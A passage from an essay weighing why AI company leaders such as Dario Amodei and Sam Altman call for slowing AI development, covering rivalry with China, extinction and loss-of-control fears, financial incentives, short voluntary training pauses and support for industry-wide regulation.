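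Amodei cites his own life as a reason to want AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. Bostrom weighs such benefits against the danger in his models, and they help explain why Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Amodei gives rivals as another reason, arguing that if careful developers didn't build AI, authoritarian powers might. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

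Altman emphasises danger to everyone alive. He told Fortune that a 10% chance of killing everyone before the end of the decade would be unacceptable, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. His two main fears are that people lose control of AI and that one person, company or country gains too much power through it, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

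Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman also mentioned his own children while arguing that people should keep making decisions, inventing things and shaping their own future. In November 2026, he called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, so that people stay in control of the future. This call comes closer than his other arguments to an appeal on behalf of later generations, who would also lose control if people today lost it.

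Political leaders still gave rivalry as their reason for developing AI quickly. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

These arguments mostly concern people alive today and competition between countries. They don't depend on trillions of future lives being at stake. But public arguments are poor evidence of private motives. Someone who worries mainly about their daughter, or about the year 3000, may still talk about China because that persuades governments.

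### Why people who care may still not act

A company head who loves their children can have strong reasons to keep building dangerous AI. Suppose they think AI has a 5% chance of killing their child, but that if their company alone stopped, rivals would continue and the risk would fall only to 4.9%. The amounts American parents said they would pay to reduce risks to their children implied a value of up to $15 million per child's statistical life. At that rate, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $15,000. A rich parent might pay a hundred times as much, but $1.5 million is still small compared with a large stake in a leading AI company.

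They may also believe that stopping would make things worse. Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by developing safer methods that its competitors then copy. If so, a parent who cared only about their child's survival might choose to run the company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence and that the safety standards it spreads are far too low, in which case running the company endangers the child. An outsider can't tell from the decision how much the parent cares without knowing which argument the parent believes.

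Financial interests make convenient beliefs more tempting. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a reported valuation of $2 trillion. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the company's only unilateral commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside it, while any slowdown depended on others.

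Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down somewhat on their own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

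These pauses are better evidence of concern than any essay because the companies gave something up to make them, but they are short. In Bostrom's model, a six-week worldwide delay is worthwhile for a person with 40 years left to live even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points. One company's pause delays the whole world by less than six weeks if its rivals continue. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slowdown.

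Some of Anthropic's founders describe their work as a duty. In an interview reprinted as Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, Amodei agrees with a co-founder who never wanted to start a company but felt obliged to make sure AI developed safely. All the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, though they had not yet decided how. If they keep the promise, leaving a fortune to their children can't be their main reason for continuing.

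Support for rules that bind every company is a better test than a decision to stop alone, because such rules remove the fear of losing to a less careful rival. Both men pass this test on paper, since Altman backs federal safety requirements and Amodei has proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. But leading companies could also welcome strict rules that keep out smaller competitors, and Altman has said that a slowdown must not look like an attempt to capture the regulators. Their support would be more convincing if they backed rules that cost their own companies more than their rivals.
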